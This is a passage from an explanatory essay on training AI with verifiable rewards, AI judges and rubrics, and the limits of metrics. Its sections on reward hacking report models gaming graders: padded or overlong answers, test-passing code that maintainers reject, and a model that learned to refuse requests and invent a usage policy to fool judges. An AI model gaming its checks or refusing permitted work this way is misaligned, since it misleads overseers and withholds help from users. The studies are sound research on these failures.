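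Some philosophers conclude that the donor should work with a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Giving may then have a better expected result than not giving under some of those probabilities and a worse one under others. This resembles the choice between law and music, because preventing one more case of malaria wouldn't settle whether to give. Others think the donor should use a best guess, since people have to act on something.

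Tarsney's paper *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* examines whether the difficulty of prediction defeats longtermism, the view that very long-run effects mainly determine what people ought to do. It uses two simple models. In the first, civilization stays the same size. Suppose an action has a probability p of producing a better state of the world, worth an extra v each year, and each year there is a small chance r that some unrelated event wipes out the difference. The expected benefit is then roughly pv/r. If r is 1 per cent, the better state lasts 100 years on average, and if r is 0.01 per cent, it lasts 10,000. In the second model, civilization spreads through space, so the stakes grow over time. Tarsney finds that the case for longtermism holds up well if people are willing to act on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits, but that on some plausible views of the world it depends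 heavily on those probabilities.

Defenders of longtermism often point to preventing human extinction, because extinction is permanent and one can expect avoiding it to matter without predicting the details of later centuries. This answers part of the worry, but a later, unrelated catastrophe could still kill everyone, so r need not be small. The chance that a given project prevents extinction, p, also remains uncertain, and the usual ways of checking it fail. Researchers could compare the surrogate index with nine years of employment records from Riverside, but they will never have a set of past human extinctions to test an early warning sign against.

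## Training AI on answers that can be checked

Anyone can collect thousands of maths problems with known answers, and a computer can mark an attempt at one in a fraction of a second. AI developers use such problems to train language models with a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A verifiable reward is a training signal that comes from an automatic check, such as whether an answer matches the answer key or a program passes its tests.

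The method is trial and error on a huge scale, so it tests Christiano's argument. If he is right, AI models should improve fastest at tasks that are easy to check.

### How a model learns from a check

A common version of the method repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem.
2. A program checks each answer and gives it a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
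3. The training software compares each reward with the average for the group.
4. It then adjusts the model so that answers with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose the problem is to find the remainder when 7¹⁰⁰ is divided by 5, which is 1. The model writes eight answers, and two of them end with 1. The average reward is 2/8, or 0.25, and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each answer gets an advantage, which is

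(reward − average) / standard deviation.

Each of the two correct answers gets (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.73, and each of the six wrong ones gets (0 − 0.25)/0.43, or about −0.58. The software then makes every word of the correct answers slightly more likely and every word of the wrong ones slightly less likely, and moves on to another problem.

| Correct answers out of eight | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
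|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

A rare success therefore changes the model more than a routine one. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, so developers look for problems that it solves some of the time. Yue and colleagues' *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025) found that trained models solved more problems than the originals when each had one attempt per problem, but fewer when each had hundreds. The training seems mostly to have made existing abilities more reliable in those models, which were much weaker than today's.

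The answer key checks only the final answer. If one of the two correct answers came from careful reasoning and the other from a guess, both get +1.73. Over thousands of problems, guesses fail more often than good reasoning, so training tends to favor good reasoning even though the reward never measures it directly. Tests for code have a similar weakness. If a test suite tries a sorting program on only three lists, a program that stores those three lists already sorted will pass.

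If a developer asks a model for eight essays on whether 16-year-olds should vote, no program can mark any of them correct, because there is no answer key. A program could check whether each essay has at least 500 words, but if all of them do, they get the same score and the model learns nothing from them. If only some do, the model learns to write longer essays. A policy to reduce homelessness is harder to check, because its results take years to appear and a city can't try eight policies on the same people at the same time. To train on such tasks, developers have to get scores from people, reward models or AI judges, and those scores are proxies for quality.

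### From DeepSeek-R1 to machine proofs

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, but kept most of the details secret. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, DeepSeek-R1, and published its training method. An experimental version, R1-Zero, skipped the usual stage of imitating worked solutions. DeepSeek rewarded it only for correct answers and for setting out its reasoning and answer in the required format. During training, R1-Zero's score on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from about 16 to 71 per cent.

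DeepSeek avoided reward models at this stage because it had found that language models can learn to exploit them during long training. But R1-Zero's reasoning was often hard to read and switched between languages, since the reward did not account for readability. For R1 itself, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the right language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance.

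A proof checker is much stricter than an answer key because it rejects a proof if a single step fails. In 2026, AI models produced several major results that passed such checks, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, checked in the program Lean, that Alpöge announced in November. In October, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. In November, it released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges always joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. Huiberts (2026) reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved!* that the disproof also passed Lean's check.

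Mathematicians want things from a proof that no checker tests, such as understanding, the subject of the Fields medallists' complaint, and proper credit for earlier work. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), by Douglas, Gross and colleagues, accepted the result but found that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work it built on.

### Strong coding and weaker judgment

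METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long people take to do them. In the original version of this measure, the length doubled every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest update, which adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

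The models are still weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). They did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Yet METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. These two results are consistent only if METR's bar is lower than what its staff would find useful. Either way, the models have improved at a task that has no automatic check.

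Christiano's argument predicts strong coding and weak judgment, but companies have other reasons to concentrate on code, including customers who pay for it and a vast supply of existing programs to learn from. People also notice competence more easily where they can check it. No benchmark would record that a model had written an unusually wise essay about justice. Keeping the task the same and changing only the standard of success helps separate these explanations.

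### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

METR made such a comparison using SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model's solution passes the benchmark if the software then passes a set of tests. In a real project, one of the people responsible for the code, called a maintainer, reviews each proposed change before accepting it. METR asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 changes written by AI models from 2024 and 2025, without telling them who or what had written each one.

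Even after METR adjusted for inconsistency among reviewers, about half of the AI changes that passed the tests would not have been accepted. To measure the inconsistency, METR gave the maintainers 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68 per cent of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so an approval rate of 34 per cent became 50 per cent. After this adjustment, the models' test scores were on average 24 percentage points higher than their scores from maintainers.

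Some of the rejected changes didn't solve the problem or broke other parts of the software. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The tests measured reasonably well whether a program did certain things, but less well whether anyone would want to maintain it for years. In an earlier METR comparison using 18 larger tasks, reviewers found that every change that passed the tests still needed work before it could be used.

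The models may have been capable of writing acceptable code. Each had a single attempt, whereas a human developer would revise the code after a maintainer's comments, and better instructions might have prevented many of the rejections. The rates are also out of date, since the newest model dated from September 2025. It is unclear whether the gap is widening. Test scores rose about 10 points a year faster than maintainers' scores, but when METR counted only the models that were the best available when they came out, the difference shrank to 4 points, well within the margin of error.

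Automatic checks can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers often write tests to confirm one specific change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works equally well. In training, such a test would push the model away from a correct answer. In a small sample, METR found wrongly rejected changes for only 1 of 27 problems, so the tests on this benchmark were too lenient much more often than too strict.

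### OpenAI's agents at work

Companies can also study how AI performs on real work instead of tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI agents complete tasks from the company's researchers without human help.

| Time a person would need | Completed without help, March 2026 | Completed without help, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23 per cent | 46 per cent |
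| 4 to 8 hours | 13 per cent | 35 per cent |

The rise is steep, but researchers may have changed which tasks they gave agents as they learned what agents do well. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the figures therefore don't measure changes in ability alone.

Success also depended heavily on the type of task. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 per cent of the time at writing code for inference and serving (running a finished model for its users). The 25 per cent excludes any job an agent finished after a researcher answered even one question, so Udinmwen (2026) goes too far in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* by describing the result as a 75 per cent failure rate.

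Checkability doesn't easily explain this difference. Engineers can test serving code by measuring its speed and checking that the model still gives the same answers, while deciding whether an odd bump in a training run is a problem seems to take more judgment. If competence simply followed ease of checking, the two figures should be reversed.

One possible explanation is that the serving tasks were longer or harder. Serving code may also be testable in principle but impractical to test properly, because some faults appear only with thousands of users and hundreds of chips, and a developer can't recreate those conditions for each of eight attempts at each problem. And monitoring may be harder than the figures suggest. If four out of five checks involved a healthy training run, an agent that always reported "no problem" would be right 80 per cent of the time. OpenAI's figures don't show which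 explanation is correct, but they do show that having a test for a task isn't enough to make a model good at it.

AI models manage much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the length of task that models complete 80 per cent of the time inside two AI companies with the length extrapolated from benchmarks. The extrapolated length is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. This is a good reason to distrust such extrapolations. It is weaker evidence about the effect of checkability because, as Newsroom America notes, METR's original tasks were easier than OpenAI's real ones as well as more verifiable.

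### Skills that spread beyond the checks

Training a model on checkable problems may also improve it at other things. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of the same model on maths alone. Those trained with reinforcement learning also improved in other fields, but those trained to imitate worked solutions often lost general abilities. However, most of the published models the researchers examined had improved in maths without improving much elsewhere. The tests outside maths also mostly had answer keys, so the results provide little evidence about how well models handle essays or policies.

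DeepSeek's results suggest that training on checkable answers can have only a small benefit for open-ended tasks. The company reported R1's AlpacaEval score after each stage of training. In this benchmark, an AI judge compares answers to everyday requests. A round of reinforcement learning on reasoning problems raised the score by about 6 points. The final round, which added reward models for helpfulness and safety, raised it by about 25. Some of that last gain may reflect preferences shared by the reward models and the AI judge.

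The strongest evidence against a fixed limit on AI judgment comes from Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026), which tests whether models choose good experiments. In eight open-ended AI research tasks, a model or a human expert designed the experiments and drew the conclusions. The same coding agent ran everyone's experiments, to separate research judgment from programming skill. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best attempt on each task among 24 experts, needing about 43 hours of computing for every 100 the expert needed. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

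On these tasks, a model beat experts at choosing experiments, which people often cite as a kind of judgment that is hard to measure. But Jaffe and Sherburn could score the choices only because each task produced a result soon enough to measure. They did not test whether a model can tell which research questions are worth asking, which a field might need ten years to find out. Opus 5.5 clearly beat experts when experiments decided the score, but was only borderline when METR's staff judged its designs for new tests. The two tasks differ in many other ways, but this contrast is what one would expect if easy checking matters. It also suggests that a skill can move from the unmeasurable group to the measurable one once someone finds a good way to score it.

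### A model of the cost of checking

Catalini and colleagues treat this movement as a race between two costs, the cost of having AI do a task and the cost for people to check the result. In the simplest version of their model, tasks run from 0, the easiest to automate, to 1, the hardest. The cost of automating task i is i/K, where K stands for computing power combined with accumulated knowledge. Automation is worthwhile when this cost is below the wage, w. The cost of checking a task is

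w × t / S,

where t is how long the truth about the result takes to emerge and S is the checker's experience. People can afford to check the task if this cost is below a fixed budget, B.

A programming error may show up in milliseconds, while an investor may wait years to learn whether a new company was a good bet. In the model, a long wait is expensive even if the investor does almost nothing in the meantime, because someone remains responsible for a mistake that nobody has found yet. Experience helps people judge a result before the outcome is known, but experienced people are paid more. If a checker has twice the experience and three times the wage, checking costs 50 per cent more.

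The two costs divide work into four zones. Suppose an economy has ten tasks, distributed like this:

| | People can afford to check it | Checking costs too much |
|---|---|---|
| **AI does it for less than the wage** | Safe Industrial Zone: 4 tasks | Runaway Risk Zone: 3 tasks |
| **AI costs more than the wage** | Human Artisan Zone: 1 task | Pure Tacit Zone: 2 tasks |

AI can do seven of the ten tasks cheaply, and people can afford to check five. The measurability gap, in the model's narrow sense, is the difference between these shares, 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. Three tasks, a share of 0.3, are in the Runaway Risk Zone, where firms are tempted to use AI without checking it. The gap is smaller than this share because the artisan task, which people can afford to check but AI can't yet do cheaply, offsets one of the risky tasks. Catalini and colleagues accept that the gap can be negative and that the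 danger comes from the risky tasks themselves. If K grew until AI could do all ten tasks cheaply, five would be safe and five risky, and the gap would be 0.5.

Automation can also make checking more expensive by taking over the routine work that gives people much of their experience. In the model, experience settles at (T + P)/d, where T is the share of time people spend on routine work, P is the share they spend on deliberate practice, and d is the rate at which experience fades. If T is 0.4, P is 0.1 and d is 0.1, experience settles at 5. If AI takes over most of the routine work and T falls to 0.1, experience settles at 2, and each check costs 2.5 times as much at the same wage. Catalini and colleagues recommend replacing the lost experience with realistic simulations, like those pilots use to train for emergencies they may never face.

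These results follow from assumptions, not measurements of the economy. Catalini and colleagues choose the cost formulas and take the wage, the checking budget and the growth of computing power as given. They cite other research to support parts of their argument, such as evidence that demand for entry-level workers is falling in jobs exposed to AI. But their core model doesn't estimate what share of real tasks AI can do cheaply or what share people can afford to check, so it can't show how large the gap is today or how fast it is growing.

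Once a check is automated, as with a test for code, it counts in the model as machine work, not human checking. Human checking is therefore scarce partly by definition, because it includes only what nobody has managed to automate. The model is still useful for separating whether AI can do a task from whether anyone can afford to find out how well it did.

Catalini and colleagues also argue that AI extends measurement by turning things that nobody had recorded in a usable form into data. In their account, this mainly lets firms automate more tasks, which widens the gap. But the same data can help people check work. If software could show a maintainer within minutes which parts of a long program will be hard to change later, t would fall from years to minutes, and some risky tasks would become safe. The outcome depends on whether new measurements reduce the cost of checking as quickly as the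 cost of automation, which the model does not settle. Catalini and colleagues are more pessimistic about using AI to check AI. They expect similar systems to share blind spots, so they assume that such checking would look cheap while agents drifted further from what people intended.

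## Using AI judgment to assess what metrics miss

Developers already use AI to check AI output, mostly on tasks with no answer key. An AI judge is a language model that reads an answer, an essay or an interview transcript and scores it against written instructions. It can assess qualities that no automatic test covers, such as whether advice to a frightened parent is clear, and it costs far less than a panel of doctors. Its scores are useful only if they match the judgment of experts, and still do after developers train a system to raise them.

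### From written criteria to a score

Many judges work from a rubric, which is a list of criteria with points attached. Suppose a parent writes that her baby has a fever, and a doctor writes this rubric for the reply:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Says clearly when the baby needs emergency care | 5 |
| Asks how old the baby is | 3 |
| Suggests giving fluids | 2 |
| Recommends a medicine that is unsafe for babies | −5 |

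The judge decides whether the reply meets each criterion. A program then adds up the points and divides by 10, the most a reply can earn. A reply that asks the baby's age and suggests fluids, but never mentions emergency care, scores 5/10, or 0.5. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that an answer key is the simplest case of this method, a rubric with a single criterion that a computer can check.

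HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the best-known medical example. Physicians wrote separate criteria for each of its 5,000 conversations, covering qualities such as accuracy, safety and communication.

### Comparing the judge with people

To validate a judge, researchers have people mark the same answers and see how often the marks match. The raw percentage can mislead. Suppose two raters each pass 90 per cent of answers and agree on 90 per cent. If they had passed answers at random, both would have passed 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent and both would have failed 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent, so chance alone gives 82 per cent agreement. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

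kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa here is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If each rater had passed half the answers, the same 90 per cent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.8.

Physicians show the same pattern. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 physicians compared pairs of AI answers to real clinical questions. Those who rated the same pair agreed about 75 per cent of the time, but kappa was only 0.23 to 0.38 on four of the five qualities they rated, and 0.09 on how easily someone could verify the answer.

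Since experts disagree this much, a fair test is whether the judge agrees with people as well as they agree with one another. *PRBench* (2025) makes this comparison for professional questions, *MeditronFO* (2026) for HealthBench's criteria, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) for a published text-coding study, and *LLMs for Survey Text Analysis* (2026) for 903 open survey answers. In the last two, the AI model coded texts, which in social science means sorting them by theme or content. The studies used different statistics, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

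| Material | AI with people | People with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Professional questions | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| HealthBench criteria | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Published text-coding study | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Open survey answers | 0.61 | 0.68 |

AI models can therefore stand in for an extra human rater on many tasks, though that is a modest achievement where the human raters agree only weakly with each other. They do worse on some subtler qualities. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), the scores of the strongest judge, Claude Opus 4.5, correlated with people's ratings at only 0.34 for a reply's intention and 0.35 for its style. The paper then trained its model on similarity of meaning and completeness, which the judge could score better. This was sensible, but choices like it leave hard-to-measure values out of training objectives.

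The choice of sample matters too. *The As-If Machine* (2026) used a language model to find extra examples of a rare kind of survey answer, so that the validation sample would contain enough of them to check. Because the model had picked those examples, they could make it look more accurate than it was. On 100 answers drawn at random, the model's kappa with two human raters was 0.71 and 0.66, compared with 0.80 between the humans, and the margins of error were wide. Comparing models with one another does not replace checking them against human raters. *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026) found that three models gave identical codes to 59 per cent of students' comments, and treated this agreement as evidence of reliability, not validity.

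### What a list of criteria misses

A judge can apply a rubric perfectly and still overlook a dangerous answer. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted a single error, such as a wrong dose or a missed drug interaction, in otherwise unchanged medical answers and scored both versions with the same rubric. On HealthBench and two similar benchmarks, the score often stayed the same. In one case the judge could not distinguish a safe instruction from one with a hundredfold overdose. Clinicians and medical students reviewed a sample of the planted errors and judged about 80 per cent serious enough to change the diagnosis or treatment. Rubrics worked best when they named the specific fact to check, but nobody can list in advance every mistake a model might make.

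Experts may also recognize quality that they can't break into parts. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to write legal documents at three intended levels of quality. Practising lawyers scored some with a rubric and compared others in pairs. Rankings from the comparisons had an average correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, while rankings from the rubric scores averaged 0.15, and scoring took more than twice as long. The gap was much smaller for individual judgments, where comparisons favoured the intended winner 67 per cent of the time and rubrics 54 per cent. The test assumes that giving the model different instructions produced better and worse legal work. Comparisons are also harder to audit than rubrics because they leave no record of why one document won.

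### Biases in older and newer judges

Early results encouraged people to use AI judges widely. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) notes that in early research, strong judges agreed with human preferences more than 80 per cent of the time on general chat tasks. That research also found that judges favoured answers because of their position or length, or because the judge had written them itself.

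Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, repeated such tests on two judges from 2024 and five from 2026. They changed something that shouldn't matter, counted how many verdicts changed, and subtracted the number that changed when they sent the same prompt again. Swapping the order of two answers changed 37 and 21 verdicts in 100 for the older judges, but at most 6 for the newer ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padded answers, whereas all five newer judges penalized padding so heavily that they often chose the worse answer when the better one was padded.

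An emotional tone or an added citation sways the newer judges about as much as the older ones. The judges may be partly right to react this way, since the citations were fake and the emotional rewrites may have made the answers less clear.

AI judges can also still favour their own answers. In the study by Feng and colleagues, physicians ranked GPT-5.5 last of four systems, but GPT-5.5, acting as the judge, rated its own answers highly. The average correlation between its rankings and the physicians' was −0.20, compared with 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The AI judges generally agreed with the physicians that the best system was OpenEvidence, a specialized tool. The company that makes OpenEvidence supplied most of the questions and emailed the surveys, although the physicians didn't know which system had written which answer.

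Rubrics can also favour machine writing. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), the first rubrics scored a model's scientific writing higher than human experts' writing, because they rewarded fluent summaries and penalized experts for deliberately omitting details. The researchers revised the rubrics until the experts scored higher, including on papers not used in the revision. This works only where expert writing is available and there is good reason to believe it is better than the model's.

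### Training a model against the judge

Developers increasingly use rubric scores as rewards, in place of the automatic checks they use for maths and code. Training then favours whatever raises the score, which can diverge from the intended goal, as it did in the reward model experiments by Gao and colleagues. This happens partly because a judge can misapply its rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) examined the criteria that a judge newly credited a model with meeting at each stage of training on medical questions. The share that three stronger models unanimously rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent with a weak judge, but stayed between 15 and 21 per cent with a better one.

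The rubric was also flawed, and a better judge did not fix that. About 90 per cent of its points rewarded answers for including something, and few penalized errors or irrelevant material. Training with the better judge made the answers more complete but less accurate and much wordier. When leading AI models compared answers using the rubric, they chose the trained model's on 86 per cent of questions. Without the rubric, the same models chose the untrained model's on 78 per cent.

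The way a rubric combines its criteria also matters, because adding up points lets a model make up for a missing decision with easy extras. The reply in the example above earned half the points this way without mentioning emergency care. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a small model whose HealthBench score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 with this kind of training. Its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of criteria, which practising clinicians had written to test whether an answer made the right decision for the patient. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the clinicians' criteria.

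Grouping criteria reduces this incentive. If emergency care and the baby's age form one group worth 8 points, and a reply must satisfy both to earn any of those points, the example reply scores 0.2 instead of 0.5. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered a third of the loss. A fuller version, which also cancelled a group's points for serious faults such as delaying urgent care, raised the score on the clinicians' criteria to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's score. An AI judge produced all these scores, including those on the clinicians' criteria.

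A stronger judge can make the problem harder to see. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model against judges that reason before giving a score. The model learned to refuse a request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and declare its refusal appropriate. The trick also fooled judges not used in training. On a popular creative writing test, the small model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90 per cent of the time.

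Goel, Hazra and colleagues had 25 experts compare research plans that a model wrote before and after training. The experts preferred the plans written after training 70 per cent of the time, but usually found them less feasible. It probably helped that the researchers penalized plans longer than 750 words and chose the version of the model from step 100 of training. They chose that version because, after about step 120, the scores kept rising while a stronger judge's scores began to diverge from them.

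Smaller checks have given mixed results. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), non-experts preferred the trained model in 51 per cent of 150 pairs and the untrained one in 9 per cent, while four AI judges preferred the trained model in 57 to 62 per cent. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a rubric-trained model won 12 comparisons with a rival, tied 10 and lost 8, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

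None of these studies had people score the model again at successive stages of training. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) comes closer, because three researchers rated 150 responses for harm without knowing the training step. The AI judge agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with one another (0.79 compared with 0.81). But the 0.79 was calculated over all the responses together, so it could hide a drop in the judge's accuracy late in training. Yang and colleagues did score their medical model throughout training, but they used a stronger AI judge instead of people.

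### The circularity objection

Developers train many AI judges partly on human approval. If people approve of confident answers, the judge may learn to reward confidence. A high score would then show that an answer is likely to please people, not that it is right. Christiano's contrast between persuading and informing people therefore also applies to AI judges.

Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Lukassen and colleagues also tested typed decision models, which are cheap to run and return a probability instead of text. Irrelevant changes tended to reverse these models' verdicts on the same prompts where they reversed the 2026 language models' verdicts (correlation 0.95), although some of those prompts may simply have been hard. Feng and colleagues combined three AI judges into a jury, but its rankings barely correlated with the physicians'. *Screening LLM Judges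 Without Ground Truth* cites a more hopeful result, in which a panel of small judges from different model families matched human raters better than one large judge did.

Defenders of AI judges reply that judging an answer can be easier than producing one. Goel and colleagues used a frozen copy of the original model as the judge. It was no more capable than the model it trained, but it had the advantage of seeing a rubric drawn from a published paper on the same problem. This is a good answer for research plans, but there is no published paper from which to draw a rubric for how a particular marriage or a new housing policy should turn out.

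Splitting criteria into simpler questions can also make judging more reliable. In *RubricsTree* (2026), replacing broad principles with yes-or-no questions raised a judge's agreement with health experts from a kappa of 0.43 to 0.79. But the questions have to be good. In *RubricBench* (2026), people chose the better answer 92 per cent of the time with rubrics written by humans, but only 61 per cent of the time with rubrics from an AI model. Much of the judgment therefore moves to whoever writes the questions.

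The most direct way to check an AI judge is to have experts audit a random sample of the answers it approves. Suppose a judge approves 10,000 answers, and doctors who check 200 of them reject 20. The judge's error rate among approved answers is then probably between 6 and 14 per cent, even if the judge and the model share blind spots. The audit has to be repeated after further training, because the model may have learned to produce new kinds of bad answers that the judge approves. It also can't detect an error that the doctors share, or one that takes years to harm a patient.

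### Richer descriptions of what people value

Some researchers want to change what the judge learns from. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that ratings and choices record what people prefer but not why. Someone who puts career before relationships may be ambitious or may be giving in to social pressure, and the choice looks the same either way. Written principles are too loose. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, "be helpful" could mean supplying them, refusing, or explaining the ideas behind the questions.

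One proposal is to use "thick models of value", which record values together with their reasons and their relations to one another, and set limits on what counts as a value. An existing example is the moral graph in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). An AI interviewer asks participants, for instance, how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to in choosing their words, such as whether the words are kind or supportive, rather than collecting slogans like "pro-life" or "pro-choice". The answers go onto "values cards", and the graph links two cards when people consider one wiser than the other in the same situation. Participants overwhelmingly endorsed their cards and said the process had clarified what mattered to them.

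A judge could use such cards to explain a verdict in terms that people can dispute, which a bare rating doesn't allow. But the method is still circular, because endorsing a card is another form of approval, and an interviewer that proposes the wording may influence what people endorse. Edelman and colleagues themselves raise this worry about methods that record values as plain text. Interviewing the same people again with a different model, or with a human, would show whether their cards depend on the interviewer.

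Someone also has to decide what counts as a value. One version excludes aims that are only a means to something else, such as acquiring wealth. Excluding them is the kind of value judgment Alexandrova finds in definitions of wellbeing. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations, so there is little evidence yet that they produce better decisions than ratings do.

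### Who checks the judge when experts disagree

Researchers often treat the consensus of trained people as the correct answer. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) tested this assumption on messages from schoolteachers and other educators, which three people and five AI systems had coded using 72 categories. An expert who didn't know who had done the coding preferred the human version 51.5 per cent of the time and the AI version 48.5 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. For several categories, the human coders agreed with one another but the expert preferred the AI's reading, perhaps because the coders all tended to be cautious. The study recommends AI for 12 categories, people for 15, and AI with human review of uncertain cases for 16. Those recommendations depend on one expert's judgment, and another expert might disagree.

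*Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) proposes training AI judges to match the spread of human ratings instead of a single label. If six doctors in ten would send a patient to hospital, the judge would report 60 per cent for that option. This preserves information that a majority vote loses, but if the other four are right, the judge still gives most of its weight to the wrong option.

Who should settle a disagreement depends on what it is about. A specialist or trial results can show which of two doctors is right about a safe dose. But if they disagree about how strongly to warn an anxious patient about a small risk, more medical knowledge may not help, and patients have a good claim to be consulted. In either case, the people who check a judge should not gain from a good result. A hospital choosing between AI tools could have its own doctors and some of its patients mark a few hundred recent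 answers without knowing which tool wrote them, then publish the scores and how often the markers disagreed.

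## Several indicators and expert judgment instead of a single metric

A hospital learns more when several doctors mark the same answer than when one does, because some of their mistakes cancel out. Several indicators of one good can help in the same way. Suppose an inspector rates the teaching at a school by averaging k indicators, such as test scores, classroom visits and pupils' reports. Each indicator equals the true quality of the teaching plus an error. If the errors have the same typical size and any two of them have correlation r, the share of a single indicator's error variance (its average squared error) that remains in the average is

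(1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

| Number of indicators | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 per cent | 65 per cent | 80 per cent |
| 5 | 20 per cent | 44 per cent | 68 per cent |
| 20 | 5 per cent | 34 per cent | 62 per cent |

If the errors of different indicators have a correlation of 0.6, averaging even an unlimited number of indicators would leave 60 per cent of a single indicator's error variance. A school inspector therefore learns more from a different kind of evidence than from another test. Five tests in the same week would all be misleading if half the school had flu or teachers had drilled pupils on the likely questions.

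Averaging several indicators does not protect a good that none of them measures. Manheim (2018), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, points out that if reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's score, then science, art and physical education count for nothing. He suggests adding even crude measures of what is missing, such as the time pupils spend in arts classes. A school could still fill that time with colouring sheets, but it would have less reason to abolish the classes. If nobody can find even a crude measure of a good that competes for resources, using several proxies protects it no better than using one.

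### Composites and dashboards

When indicators measure different goods, someone has to decide whether to combine them. Suppose hospital A scores 90 for short waits and 50 for safety, while hospital B scores 60 and 75. With equal weights, A comes first by 70 to 67.5. If safety counts twice as much as waiting, B comes first by 70 to about 63. The weights are a value judgment, as they are in the Human Development Index, so more data on the hospitals won't show which weights are right.

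A dashboard that shows all four numbers leaves this judgment to its readers. A patient who needs an operation has to choose one hospital, and a minister may have money to expand only one. They will weigh waits against safety in their heads, perhaps differently each time, and nobody else can check how they did it.

One compromise is to publish the separate scores along with the weights at which the ranking changes. Here, hospital A comes first if safety gets less than about 55 per cent of the weight. People can then argue about whether safety deserves more than that, which is easier than agreeing on an exact figure. If one hospital were better on both scores, it would come first whatever the weights.

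### Changing the proxy or stopping in time

Neth considers several ways to avoid the harm of maximizing a proxy, including changing the proxy repeatedly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell worked out an ideal version of this, in which people repeatedly move resources from the feature where they do the least good to the feature where they do the most, and hold everything else constant. A school might find that pupils would benefit most from another hour of music and least from another hour of test practice, and replace an hour of test practice with an hour of music. Under the compactness condition, repeating such swaps leads to the best feasible state. But the school would have to know how much an hour of music is worth compared with everything else it does, and if it knew that, it wouldn't need a proxy.

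Another remedy is to use several proxies and require good results on all of them. Machine learning researchers do this with multiple reward models. This approach assumes that the proxies cover everything important, which is hard to guarantee when some of those things are difficult to measure.

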